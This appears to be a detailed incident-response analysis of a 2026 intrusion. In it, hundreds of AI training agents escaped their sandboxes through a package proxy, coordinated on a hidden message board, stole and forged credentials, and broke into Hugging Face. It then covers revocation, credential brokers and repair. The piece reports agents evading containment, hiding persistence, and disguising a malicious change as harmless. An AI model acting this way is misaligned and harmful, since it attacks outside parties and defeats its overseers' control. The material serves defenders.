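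noze gives the count for each day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of the actions therefore date from before 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed its secrets. The record of those two days probably rests mostly on logs from a machine that agents controlled, so it deserves less confidence than the rest.

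OpenAI's records support the overall sequence. Hugging Face's first recorded action was at 02:28 on 9 July. At 03:32, an agent posted instructions on the message board for breaking into the outside machine, and agents first ran commands on that machine at 08:30.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its analysis agents put events in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. It first tried leading commercial models through their makers' online services, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. The model helped decipher most of the files the attacking agents had encrypted.

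At OpenAI, filters also blocked some of Wijk and colleagues' analysis until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. SANS Internet Storm Center warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A team should choose a model in advance, test it on material from an old attack, and either run it locally or get written permission from its provider. The model should have no access to other systems, since the logs may contain text that steers it.

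Hugging Face has not published an error rate for its analysis. It also described the intruder as a single agent, which was a reasonable inference from server logs, but hundreds of agents took part.

### Files recovered from public repositories

Agents had used public Hugging Face repositories to store tools and stolen data, and the security firm HiddenLayer noticed two of these repositories during the breach through its monitoring. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes a catalogue of 544 files and other objects, of which the firm retrieved 510. The page for its longer paper, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, gives the same number retrieved but a catalogue of 547. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so deleting the repositories would not have removed every copy. Subscribers could still obtain the files there at the end of July.

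The uploads ran from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 that night, for reasons they could not determine. The uploads may have ended because the agents making them had stopped.

HiddenLayer found four systems for sending commands to compromised machines. Agents had written the same cluster-access routine at least three times, and had used one exploit on six copies of a program within six minutes. HiddenLayer described an actor with immense ability but a limited memory and no coherent strategy. It listed several possible causes, including many copies of a model working in parallel, but could not determine from the files which applied. The transcripts show that about 700 agents took part, so parallel agents are the most likely main cause of this pattern. A repair team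 that expects one intruder may stop looking after it removes one command system.

The files also offer some evidence of the agents' motive. One set contained the remains of an earlier security evaluation, including the grader's feedback and the transcript of the AI agent that took it. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had less use for the feedback, so this fits Wijk and colleagues' account somewhat better than Hugging Face's. But HiddenLayer also found tools for searching backup disks and cloud accounts, which went far beyond what either aim required, and it does not think the files can establish the agents' intentions.

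| Investigator | Main evidence | What the investigator could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs and some of the agents' logs from their outside base | The agents' reasoning, and events inside OpenAI |
| HiddenLayer | 510 files from two public repositories | How the agents got in, the contents of many encrypted files, and anything outside those hours |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Server records, the agents' training, and events after 13 July |
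| OpenAI | Its own logs, transcripts and preserved storage | Most of Hugging Face's internal records |

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt expected to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they pointed out problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and their conclusions changed as the data improved. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these they concluded that PHASEONE, a word that recurred on the board, was a stage in the agents' plan. On the third visit they had another 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for any agent that used the board and which partly overlapped with the first set. PHASEONE turned out to be the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

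The simpler search was better because it didn't depend on assumptions about what the intrusion looked like. A search for known attack steps may miss agents that only coordinated or recruited.

According to Semafor, the transcripts were about as long as 10,000 novels. The investigators' analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, too many to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

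In other errors, the analysis agents played down the attackers' deception. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the attacker was being deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may be too charitable to the attackers and may exaggerate how well they coordinated. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, was misleading them, though they saw no sign of it.

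Using AI analysts was reasonable in the time available, but a team with more time could give the same transcripts to models from different developers and examine any disagreements. A person should read the original record behind every conclusion that would change the repair.

### How far back to look

The earliest known date of the intrusion changed as OpenAI investigated. Willison's timeline of OpenAI's Black Hat talk in early August starts on 8 May, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also dates the earliest activity in the talk to May. OpenAI's report at the end of August still begins its narrative on 8 May, but lists a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, 18 days earlier.

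OpenAI calls the 20 April write the earliest confirmed one in 2026 to one particular Artifactory instance. OpenAI had at least one other instance, where agents were holding two-way conversations by 17 June. Agents may also have written earlier files that nobody recognised as theirs, so 20 April is only the latest possible start date.

How far back a team can look depends on how long it keeps its logs. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 90 days after the April file. A company that kept logs for 30 days could have looked back only to 19 June. It would have seen the new administrator accounts of 26 June, but not the first board messages or the first indirect internet access in May, and might have concluded that the intrusion began in June.

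A team can work out the scope of a break-in in rounds, as it does when drawing a reach map. It starts with one sign of the intruder, such as an account name, an address or a file, and searches all its logs for it. It then repeats the search with every machine or account that a match reveals. OpenAI's investigation worked roughly this way. A file in outside storage led to the account that held it, and the files saved from that account led to Hugging Face.

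Besides establishing the dates an investigation should cover, responders should check other possible targets for signs of the same intruder, as NIST advises in SP 800-61. Agents first made Artifactory contact an internal service on 12 June, so from that date the investigation also had to cover systems inside the network. After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of transcripts for similar behaviour. It found that, in rare cases, agents had set up their own channels while several of its models were in training, even when it had not given them a tool for working together. Before such a search, a team should list every place where it stores transcripts, because Anthropic's first review of its past runs missed a whole set of transcripts.

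An investigation's end date can also exclude relevant evidence. OpenAI set 13 July as the end of Wijk and colleagues' investigation, but the copy of the board had entries up to 19 July. The investigators noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and begun signing messages, but did not look into it because the dates were out of scope.

### "No evidence" and "did not happen"

Companies often report finding no evidence of a particular kind of damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls these bounded findings and points out that even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction, that does not prove that nothing left the environment.

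How much such a finding is worth depends on whether the search would have found the damage. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the event happened, and d the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that agents altered a package. If its search would detect nine in ten such changes, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would detect only three in ten, the chance is still about 15%. A team can estimate its detection rate by planting harmless examples of such changes in a copy of the logs and counting how many its analysts find. It should not tell the analysts, human or AI, which entries it planted.

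In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The second finding is stronger because verification usually means comparing every item with a trusted copy. Two weeks later, HiddenLayer reported that the agents' files included a change to a container image, for a purpose it could not determine. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hugging Face, since the image may have belonged to someone else. OpenAI separately reported that one of its agents had added an image label in another user's storage account. Outsiders can't tell whether the Hugging Face and HiddenLayer reports conflict without knowing which images Hugging Face checked.

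OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems fetched the false CyberGym image, but it does not say which records it searched. Artifactory's own logs would be poor evidence, because agents were running commands on the service by 13 July. The hosts' records of which images they started, including the images' hashes, would be much better evidence.

A useful report would state what the team searched, which dates the search covered and whether an agent could have altered the records. Customers learn much more from "We compared every published package with copies from March and found no differences" than from "we found no evidence of tampering".

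### What outside investigators and authorities need

METR had already described what a proper outside investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues received only some of what METR said was needed.

| What METR asked for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
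| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agents' training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. Outside findings on these subjects could have embarrassed the company most. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

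A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that the investigation was not truly independent. The commenter said METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and for free computing credits, while OpenAI gets good publicity without full scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms.

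Wijk and colleagues wrote in their report that, except where they had noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They said OpenAI also answered their questions, gave them more data when they asked and invited them back. But they acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

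The commenter is largely right about independence, though the lack of it weakens some findings more than others. Wijk and colleagues had little reason to slant their description of the agents, and OpenAI gains nothing obvious from an account in which 700 of its agents attacked another company. The bigger problem is what Wijk and colleagues could not investigate. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of why responders let the run continue on 27 June, or of what happened in the five and a half hours before they stopped it on 19 July. To answer those questions without the company's permission, an investigator would need a legal right to the records, like the one aviation accident investigators have in the United States.

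Authorities also need evidence of what a company's staff intended. Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion, and a commenter replied that intent would be hard to prove. The agents' transcripts would do little to prove it, because the relevant intent is that of OpenAI's staff. Prosecutors would need alert tickets, chat messages and on-call notes. A company should stop deleting these records as soon as it suspects that its agents have reached someone else's systems.

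Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. Reporting early lets the authorities ask other companies to keep their records, which an ordinary victim can't compel them to do. The agents had used machines or accounts at several companies, and those companies' next scheduled deletions may erase some of the logs that could show what the agents did there. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, according to CyberScoop.

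## Revoking credentials, and issuing them so that they can be revoked

Once the evidence is safe, a team can list all the credentials the agents used or could have read, and start revoking them. OpenAI's responders revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but four days later agents obtained new ones from the rebuilt package service. Some credentials stop working when an administrator deletes a database record. Others stop only when every server gets a new key, and some belong to another company. A team that confuses these types may believe it has locked an intruder out when it hasn't.

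### What cancels each kind of credential

Some tokens are random strings that the service looks up in a database to find the holder's rights. Deleting the database record cancels the token once any temporary copies of the record expire. A signed token contains the holder's name and rights, and an expiry date. The service checks its signature with a verification key and needs no database, which is convenient when thousands of sandboxes make requests at once. But this check doesn't show whether someone has cancelled the token.

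| Credential | How to cancel it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Change it | Sessions and tokens that someone already obtained with it |
| Token that the service looks up | Delete its record | Nothing, once temporary copies expire |
| Signed token, checked without a lookup | Add it to a blocklist, replace the signing key, or wait for it to expire | The token, on any service that doesn't consult the blocklist |
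| Refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens | Delete its record | Access tokens it has already produced, until they expire |
| Signing key | Remove the matching verification key from every service that accepts it | Forged tokens, on any service that still has the old verification key |
| Temporary cloud credential | Refuse everything issued to that machine before a given time | New ones, if the intruder can still request them |
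| Cluster service account | Delete the account and create a new one | Its tokens, on outside services that check only the signature |
| VPN key | Delete the key and remove every device that joined with it | Devices already on the network |
| Key issued by another company | Ask the owner or the issuer to cancel it | The key, until one of them acts |

Deleting a user often leaves the user's tokens working. Suppose an account receives a signed token on Monday, valid for 30 days, and an administrator deletes the account on Tuesday. A service that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept the token for another 29 days. Some services also check that the account still exists. The easiest way to find out whether a service does this is to create a test account, issue it a token, delete the account and try the token.

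A stolen signing key makes it pointless to cancel tokens one at a time. Whoever holds the key can create new tokens with any name, rights and expiry date, and a blocklist contains only known tokens. Every service has to stop accepting the old key, which also cancels every legitimate token signed with it. Everyone must then log in again, and programs that can't do so automatically break. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the Hugging Face breach by a company that sells credential management, gives this disruption as the reason teams put off replacing signing keys.

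Two examples from that breach show that access can continue after the credential used to gain it is revoked. Agents got a cluster to issue 24-hour tokens for its storage software's accounts. Changing the password or key they had used to get in would not have cancelled those tokens. Agents also used a stolen key 181 times to enrol devices in Hugging Face's VPN, a private network that runs over the internet. Deleting such a key prevents further enrolments but normally doesn't disconnect devices that have already joined.

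Temporary cloud credentials expire within hours, and an administrator can usually block all those issued to a machine before a chosen time. The machine then fetches a new one, but an intruder who is still on it can do the same.

### The order of work

1. Close the way in, by disconnecting the compromised service or blocking the route the agents used.
2. Work from a clean machine that the intruder could never have reached, with an administrator login that nobody has used on the affected systems.
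3. Replace signing keys, and remove the old verification keys everywhere.
4. Cancel refresh tokens, then access tokens.
5. Remove the accounts that the agents made.
6. Rotate every secret that a compromised system could read, whether or not anyone saw the agents use it.

The team should revoke signing keys before tokens, because an intruder with the key can instantly sign new tokens to replace the cancelled ones. It should also revoke refresh tokens before access tokens, because an intruder can use a remaining refresh token to get another access token. Accounts and tokens are harder to put in order, since an intruder can use an account to request new tokens and an administrator's token to create new accounts. The team should therefore keep the compromised service disconnected until it has dealt with both and checked again for new accounts and tokens.

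NHI Mgmt Group's *What should security teams do* (2026), which is about stolen browser and cloud credentials, likewise advises isolating and reinstalling a suspect machine before logging in to anything or rotating secrets. An intruder who controls a machine gets any new password that an administrator types on it.

The same thing can happen on a server. Suppose OpenAI's responders had replaced Artifactory's signing key at 15:00 on 19 July, three hours after the alert, but left the service connected. At 15:59 agents became administrators of the machine Artifactory ran on. An administrator can read the files and memory of every program on a machine, so the agents could have copied the new key within minutes, while the responders believed it was secure.

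The team should also replace the secrets in step 6 in order, so that if credential A gives access to credential B, A is replaced first. On 19 July agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. If a team replaces the secrets while the cloud credentials still work, the agents can read the new ones too. Sometimes two credentials each give access to the other, so neither is safe to replace first. The team then has to create a new administrator identity outside the affected systems and use it to replace both credentials while those systems are offline.

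### Rotating what was within reach

Rotating only the credentials that agents used can leave other credentials they read still valid. According to Delinea's account of the Hugging Face breach, agents read one production secret that contained 136 keys, including the VPN key and a credential for the service that connects staff to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given that service the same credential on every cluster, with full administrator rights, and the agents gained those rights on two clusters within one second.

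Evidence of what an intruder took is also incomplete. Hugging Face found very few secrets in its first automated scan of the agents' captured traffic. It found about four times as many after decoding what the agents had encoded. Rotating only the secrets from the first scan would have left about three quarters of the secrets it eventually found still working.

Hugging Face had begun a wider precautionary rotation of credentials by 16 July, and advised its users to replace their access tokens too. It eventually replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered. Delinea argues that this was proportionate, because a company with long-lived, shared credentials can't prove what an intruder did not reach. Delinea has a commercial interest in replacing such credentials, but its argument is still sound.

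Replacing hundreds of secrets can take weeks, so the team needs to decide which to replace first. The first should be credentials that give access to other credentials, such as those for the cloud account, the build system and the secrets store. The monitoring tool's credentials should come soon after, because responders depend on that tool to see whether the intruder is back.

Replacing an encryption key doesn't protect data that an intruder has already copied, so the team also has to replace every secret that the old key encrypted.

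### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

In October 2023 an intruder used a token stolen from Okta, a company that manages employee logins, to get into systems at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than a day before Okta told it about the breach. It then set out to replace all of the thousands of leaked credentials, but missed four because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

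*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that the intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the original break-in. By the next day, the intruder had used one service token and one service account to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. On 16 November the intruder used the service account to create a user that looked like an ordinary employee, as a way back in if Cloudflare removed the service account. The intruder also read tickets about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

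On 22 November the intruder installed a remote-control tool on the server, then viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the server. On 23 November the intruder added the service account to an administrators' group, which was followed two minutes later by an automatic alert. Responders disabled the service account 35 minutes after the alert, and found and disabled the fake employee account 48 minutes later. Neither step removed the remote-control tool. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, about 17 hours after responders disabled the second account.

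Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, in an effort that ran from 27 November to 5 January.

Cloudflare missed only four credentials out of thousands, but even that low error rate is too high when revoking credentials. A team that overlooks one credential in 500 has an 85% chance of leaving at least one of 956 secrets working. More careful lists help only a little. It is better to try every old credential from a clean machine and confirm that each service refuses it, which would have found the four that Cloudflare missed. This test requires a sealed list of the old values, which the team destroys afterwards.

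Credentials that seem unused need to be deleted too. Deleting one that nobody uses does no harm, and if somebody does use it, something breaks and the team learns who depends on it.

### How long OpenAI's credentials would have lasted

The OpenAI intrusion involved several kinds of credential with very different lifetimes. OpenAI has not published expiry dates for all of them, so the table assumes that those without a known date do not expire.

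| Credential | When agents had it | How long it would have worked without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared package credential | In use on the message board from 12 May | Indefinitely; OpenAI revoked it on 5 July, after 54 days |
| Anonymous tokens | Issued 9 July, 16:03 | Until 9 July 2027, or 355 days after the alert of 19 July |
| Artifactory signing key | Stolen 13 July, 08:46 | Indefinitely, and able to sign tokens with any expiry date |
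| 956 stored secrets | Read 19 July, 14:43 | Until each one's next rotation: 45 days on average if that happens every 90 days |
| Last known administrator account | Created 19 July, 16:48 | Indefinitely; responders deleted it after about 8 hours |

On 26 June, agents used the shared credential to gain administrator rights. After the rebuild of 5 and 6 July, new workloads no longer received that credential. But the rebuilt service still answered some callers that had no credential, and on 9 July it issued tokens by another route to agents, each valid for a year.

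These tokens were anonymous, so there was no user to delete and responders could revoke only the tokens themselves. Agents tried and failed to use them to gain administrator rights, so the tokens probably gave access to little beyond the package service. The failures are also weak evidence that the administrator credentials from June no longer worked. Still, anonymous access has the main fault of a shared credential, because nobody can tell the callers apart.

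Agents stole the signing key on 13 July and within half an hour were using a forged administrator token to look through Artifactory's users, permissions and licences. They left one copy of the key in the service's cache and sent another to an outside site. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the cached copy, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. OpenAI notes that agents that can make administrator credentials on demand don't need to keep a program hidden on the server.

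Only a new key would have stopped the forgery on 19 July. Fixing the flaw of 13 July would not have stopped it because the agents no longer needed the flaw, and clearing the cache would have left the outside copy of the key. But OpenAI did not know about the theft until it investigated the alert of 19 July.

A team could replace its signing key every day as a routine precaution. This alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the flaw was still open and agents could have stolen each new key. A stronger design, which Delinea recommends, keeps the key on a separate signing service that never releases it. An intruder who controls the package service can still request signatures, so the signing service should refuse to sign any token valid for more than, say, an hour. Tokens signed on 13 July would then have expired before 19 July, and the later agents would have had to break in again.

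Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. While the stolen key remained valid, any agent that could contact Artifactory could have recreated them. OpenAI doesn't report when it replaced the key, but it blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory the same day, so agents inside the sandboxes could no longer use the key.

### Credentials that belong to someone else

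OpenAI could not revoke Hugging Face's credentials, so on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel the ones OpenAI's responders had found in the outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

Willison picked this as the best detail in the story, and it is also the most useful for other teams. A routine request to cancel some leaked keys showed that the two companies might be investigating the same intruder. If OpenAI had deleted the files without telling anyone, the link might have taken much longer to find.

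Either the user a leaked key belongs to or the company that issued it can usually cancel it. The issuer is normally faster because it doesn't need to know what the key was for, but the user knows what else the key opens and what will break. Both may need to be told, as with the 14 Hugging Face user credentials that agents found in a public dataset. Delinea cites a 28 July update in which OpenAI reported that agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

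To reach an owner, the team can do the following:

- Identify the issuer from the key's format or from the service the agents used it on.
- Write to the issuer's security contact, which many companies publish on their website in a file called security.txt, and telephone if the key is in use.
- Describe the key without sending it, for example by its first few characters and its hash, and include when and from which addresses the agents used it.
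- Ask for confirmation that the key has stopped working.
- If nobody answers, go to the national cybersecurity agency or the police, who may have other contacts.

Nobody should log in with the key to find out whose it is, as that would be another unauthorised access.

Asking for confirmation matters because an owner may be slow to act. According to Cloudflare, the security company BeyondTrust first warned Okta about the breach of Okta's systems on 2 October 2023. The intruder used the Okta token against Cloudflare 16 days later. Until the owner confirms, the team should assume that the key still works.

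### Old leaks that still work

OpenAI's agents found the key to the outside storage account in a public archive of old text posts at 18:14 on 9 July, and were uploading files with it 45 minutes later.

GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets such as keys, counted about 28.65 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from the year before, according to Docker. It also found that code written with AI help leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. Digital Applied's *Secrets Management & Key Rotation* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 had not been cancelled and still worked in January 2026.

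Truffle Security, which makes tools for finding leaked secrets, searched 7.6 petabytes of AI training data and tried the credentials it found. Of 6,802 logins for MongoDB databases, 6,121 (90%) still worked. It also found 3,343 working keys for Amazon's cloud. The exposure is less serious than it looks, because many of the databases appear to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median one held only 2.8 megabytes. But 89 held more than a gigabyte, and one working login belonged to a US defence contractor.

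Agents can try thousands of old keys, which human intruders rarely had the patience to do, so a team should search its own public code, old images and published datasets for secrets and revoke any it finds, however old.

A malicious package can also search for credentials. Docker describes malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, that appeared on a public registry in August 2025. Once installed, they searched the machine for secrets and, if it had an AI coding agent, prompted the agent to help. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different stolen secrets, of which more than 1,100 still worked when it checked. The attackers also used stolen GitHub tokens to make private code public, which exposed more secrets. Any secret inside a sandbox can be stolen this way, even if the agent there behaves perfectly.

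### Keeping the real key outside the sandbox

Sandboxes should preferably hold no real secrets. Instead, a credential broker, which is a program outside the sandbox, can add credentials to requests as they leave. Docker sells sandboxes that work this way, and OpenAI's developer documentation describes a similar arrangement for its customers.

1. The sandbox starts with a placeholder, a meaningless string, where the key would normally be.
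2. The agent makes an ordinary request that contains the placeholder.
3. The broker checks whether this sandbox may use this key with this destination.
4. If so, it swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request.

An agent that posts the placeholder on a message board gives away nothing useful, as long as the broker identifies each sandbox by its network connection rather than by the placeholder.

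A broker also makes rotation easier. TRM Labs, which set one up for its internal agents, points out that the secrets stay in their existing store. The team can replace a key there without restarting any sandbox. In an emergency, the broker can also stop using a key at once.

A broker prevents an agent from stealing a key, but not from misusing it through permitted requests. The broker should therefore limit the type of request as well as the destination. The key used for an agent that only reads a code repository shouldn't allow writing to it. The broker also has to remove the real key from replies, because some services repeat parts of a request, which can return the key to the sandbox.

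Sandboxes can contact the broker, and it holds every key they need, so an agent that took it over would get all of them. Hugging Face's cluster connector was a kind of broker, and its single shared credential gave access to almost everything. A sandbox broker should serve one run, hold only that run's keys and have the same isolation as any other service the agents can reach.

Credentials can be temporary. Vault, HashiCorp's secrets store, can create a credential when a program requests one, limit it to the rights that program needs, and log each request. Amazon's temporary cloud credentials can last as little as 15 minutes. Delinea writes that temporary credentials do not need to be rotated, but the permanent credential that the store uses to create them does.

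Short credential lifetimes help most when time passes between theft and use, as it did between 13 and 19 July, and much less against an intruder who is still inside and can keep requesting new credentials.

### One credential or a thousand

Suppose a run has 1,000 agents, each in its own sandbox, and each attempt takes six hours. In one design, all the sandboxes share one credential for the package service, valid for 90 days. In the other, each sandbox has its own credential, which lasts an hour, works only from that sandbox and renews automatically. Someone then notices a suspicious request to the package service.

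| | One shared credential | One credential per sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes that may have sent the request | 1,000 | 1 |
| Sandboxes that lose access if responders cancel the credential | 1,000 | 1 |
| Work lost if interrupted attempts have to start again | 3,000 sandbox-hours | 3 sandbox-hours |
| Longest time a stolen copy works if nobody notices | 90 days | 1 hour |
| Who receives the replacement | All 1,000 sandboxes, including the hostile one | Nobody |

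The estimates of lost work assume that attempts are halfway through on average. If ten such alerts arrive in a day, cancelling the shared credential each time would lose 30,000 sandbox-hours, more than the 24,000 that the whole run can do in a day, so responders would soon stop cancelling it. With separate credentials, responding to the same ten alerts would lose 30 sandbox-hours, so responders could act on suspicion alone. Issuing 1,000 credentials an hour is about one every four seconds, a small load for most identity services.

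Separate credentials help less when many agents cooperate. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents cooperated through their message board. If 600 of the 1,000 agents joined an attack, responders would have to cancel 600 credentials and might as well stop the run. The separate credentials would still let them identify which agents to study.

Separate credentials would not have prevented the events of 26 June either, because the flaw in Artifactory turned a single ordinary credential into an administrator's. But the logs would have shown which sandbox was responsible. On 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, they could have searched for everything else that sandbox had done, and might have found the two new administrator accounts.

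### An inventory that people have practised with

A team can only revoke credentials it knows about. An inventory should record, for each one, who issued it, what it gives access to, where copies are stored, which programs depend on it, how to cancel it and how long it keeps working after that. It should also list the credentials that each machine can read, because responders will usually start from a compromised machine. The broker and the secrets store can produce much of this automatically. Credentials created outside the normal route, such as a key that an engineer pasted into a configuration file two years ago, are harder to inventory.

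In routine credential rotation, the old and new keys both work for a while so that programs can switch over without interrupting the service. Digital Applied argues that teams already know how to do this and that the difficulty lies in automating it, which is true of routine rotation. But routine rotations don't prepare a team for a theft, when the overlap would give the intruder more time. The old key then has to stop working at once, and anything that still depends on it breaks.

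A rehearsal should practise the emergency version in a copy of the training environment. Someone declares a machine compromised, and the team replaces every credential the machine could read, including signing keys, with no period when both old and new credentials work. The programs that break reveal dependencies missing from the inventory. The exercise ends when someone has tried all the old credentials and every service has rejected them. The team then records in the inventory how long this took.

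## Patch, rebuild or replace

Cancelling credentials locks out an intruder who depends on them, but it does not repair the systems the intruder has been in. Someone still has to decide when a compromised service is fixed, which can mean three things: the flaw that let the intruder in is closed; the system's state is trustworthy, with no account, plugin or key left that would let the intruder back in; or the design no longer gives the same opening to whoever finds the next flaw. A service can meet one of these conditions and fail the other two. OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory's design on 8 July 2026 and its state on 19 July.

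### What each repair changes

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The faulty code | Accounts, plugins, keys and files that the intruder left, and the design |
| Rebuild | The whole system, recreated from clean sources | Every flaw in the software that nobody has fixed yet, and the design |
| Replace | The component, or the way other systems depend on it | Anything the intruder left on neighbouring systems |

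A patch does not clean a compromised server. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, JFrog changed Artifactory on 5 September 2026 so that, by default, it refuses new plugins sent to it over the network. OpenAI's agents had used plugins to run commands on the service in June. But according to the same release notes, plugins already on the server's disk keep working after the upgrade, so an administrator who upgrades a compromised server also keeps the intruder's plugin.

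In its July upgrade instructions for some installations, JFrog tells administrators to reuse the existing master key and join key rather than generate new ones. This is good advice for an ordinary upgrade, because the service needs its old master key to read the secrets it has stored, but not after a break-in, when the intruder may have the keys. On 19 July, agents read both kinds of key for OpenAI's Artifactory.

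A rebuild removes plugins and accounts, provided the team doesn't copy them back from a backup. The backup has to be older than the intrusion, and the known start date tends to move as the investigation goes on. If OpenAI had restored its package service from a copy made in early June, it would have brought back the files that agents had been writing since 20 April. A package proxy is easy to rebuild because it can download its packages again, so the team can delete the entire cache and keep only a list of registries and a configuration that a person has read line by line. A customer database is much harder to rebuild because the team can't download the data again and has to check it.

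A rebuilt server running the same software has the same flaws. OpenAI could not have avoided this by upgrading in July, because JFrog had not yet released a fix for any of the flaws that agents are known to have used after the rebuild.

Replacement helps only if the design changes. If OpenAI had swapped Artifactory for a rival's package proxy but kept the same internet connection and the same agents as users, the agents would still have had a possible route to the internet.

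### The repair of 5 to 7 July

According to OpenAI, responders trying to restore Artifactory after the outage of 4 July noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. The rebuilt service came online 5 hours and 26 minutes later, at 01:16 on 6 July.

In that time and during the rest of 6 July, besides patching, they rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the faulty token routes and limited the kinds of request that agents could make.

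The repair was carried out quickly, over a holiday weekend, and it worked against the things it covered. OpenAI records no further use of the June token flaw, and agents needed a different flaw to become administrators again on 13 July. There is also no sign that anyone got back in through an account or plugin from June.

The rebuilt service still failed. At 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after it came online, an agent reached a public website through it. That interval overstates how well the repair worked. The agents that got out were working on cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI had restarted on 7 July, so the service had withstood that kind of agent for about a day at most.

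### What the repair left in place

The rebuilt Artifactory could still contact the internet, and the same kinds of agent could still contact it. OpenAI describes the rebuild as a fix for one problem, the one responders had found, which was a route from an ordinary reader's credential to an administrator's. But the agents had been using Artifactory to reach the internet since 26 May, a month before they became administrators. The limits on request types may have been meant to address this as well. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, which suggests that some of the earlier methods no longer worked.

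The responders had evidence of the wider problem. By 26 June, agents were using the message board to share instructions for reaching outside addresses, and the preserved storage contained that board. Nobody could have read weeks of messages in five and a half hours, but a simple search of the storage for web addresses would probably have found some of the instructions. OpenAI could have waited to restart the cybersecurity evaluations until somebody had looked.

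Willison's timeline, which follows OpenAI's conference talk, lists deleting the messages as a step in the repair. But the deletion was probably a side effect of the rebuild, since the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. Agents still had the means to start another one.

Agents had been holding conversations on a second Artifactory instance since 17 June. OpenAI has not reported whether the responders rebuilt that one too.

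The repair also left the agents unchanged. Some of them ran on a model that had trained while the first board and the internet route were available, and rebuilding a server does not change what a model has learned.

On 6 July, OpenAI should have either restored the service for ordinary research and kept the cybersecurity evaluations away from it, or blocked its outbound connections at a firewall and loaded the packages from a separate machine. Either measure would have delayed some work by days, and responders could have chosen either one knowing only that agents had taken over a server connected to the internet. Waiting for JFrog would not have been enough, since the public fix for the token flaw came on 15 July and the other fixes came later.

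### The return of 19 July

The second return was possible because the signing key that agents had stolen on 13 July still worked. They didn't need any flaw in Artifactory to become administrators again.

The two returns call for different remedies. A new signing key and an empty cache would have prevented the takeover of 19 July but not the escape of 8 July, which came through a freshly rebuilt server. Cutting the service's internet connection would have blocked the escape, but agents could still have used a stolen key, at least if they had found a copy inside the service.

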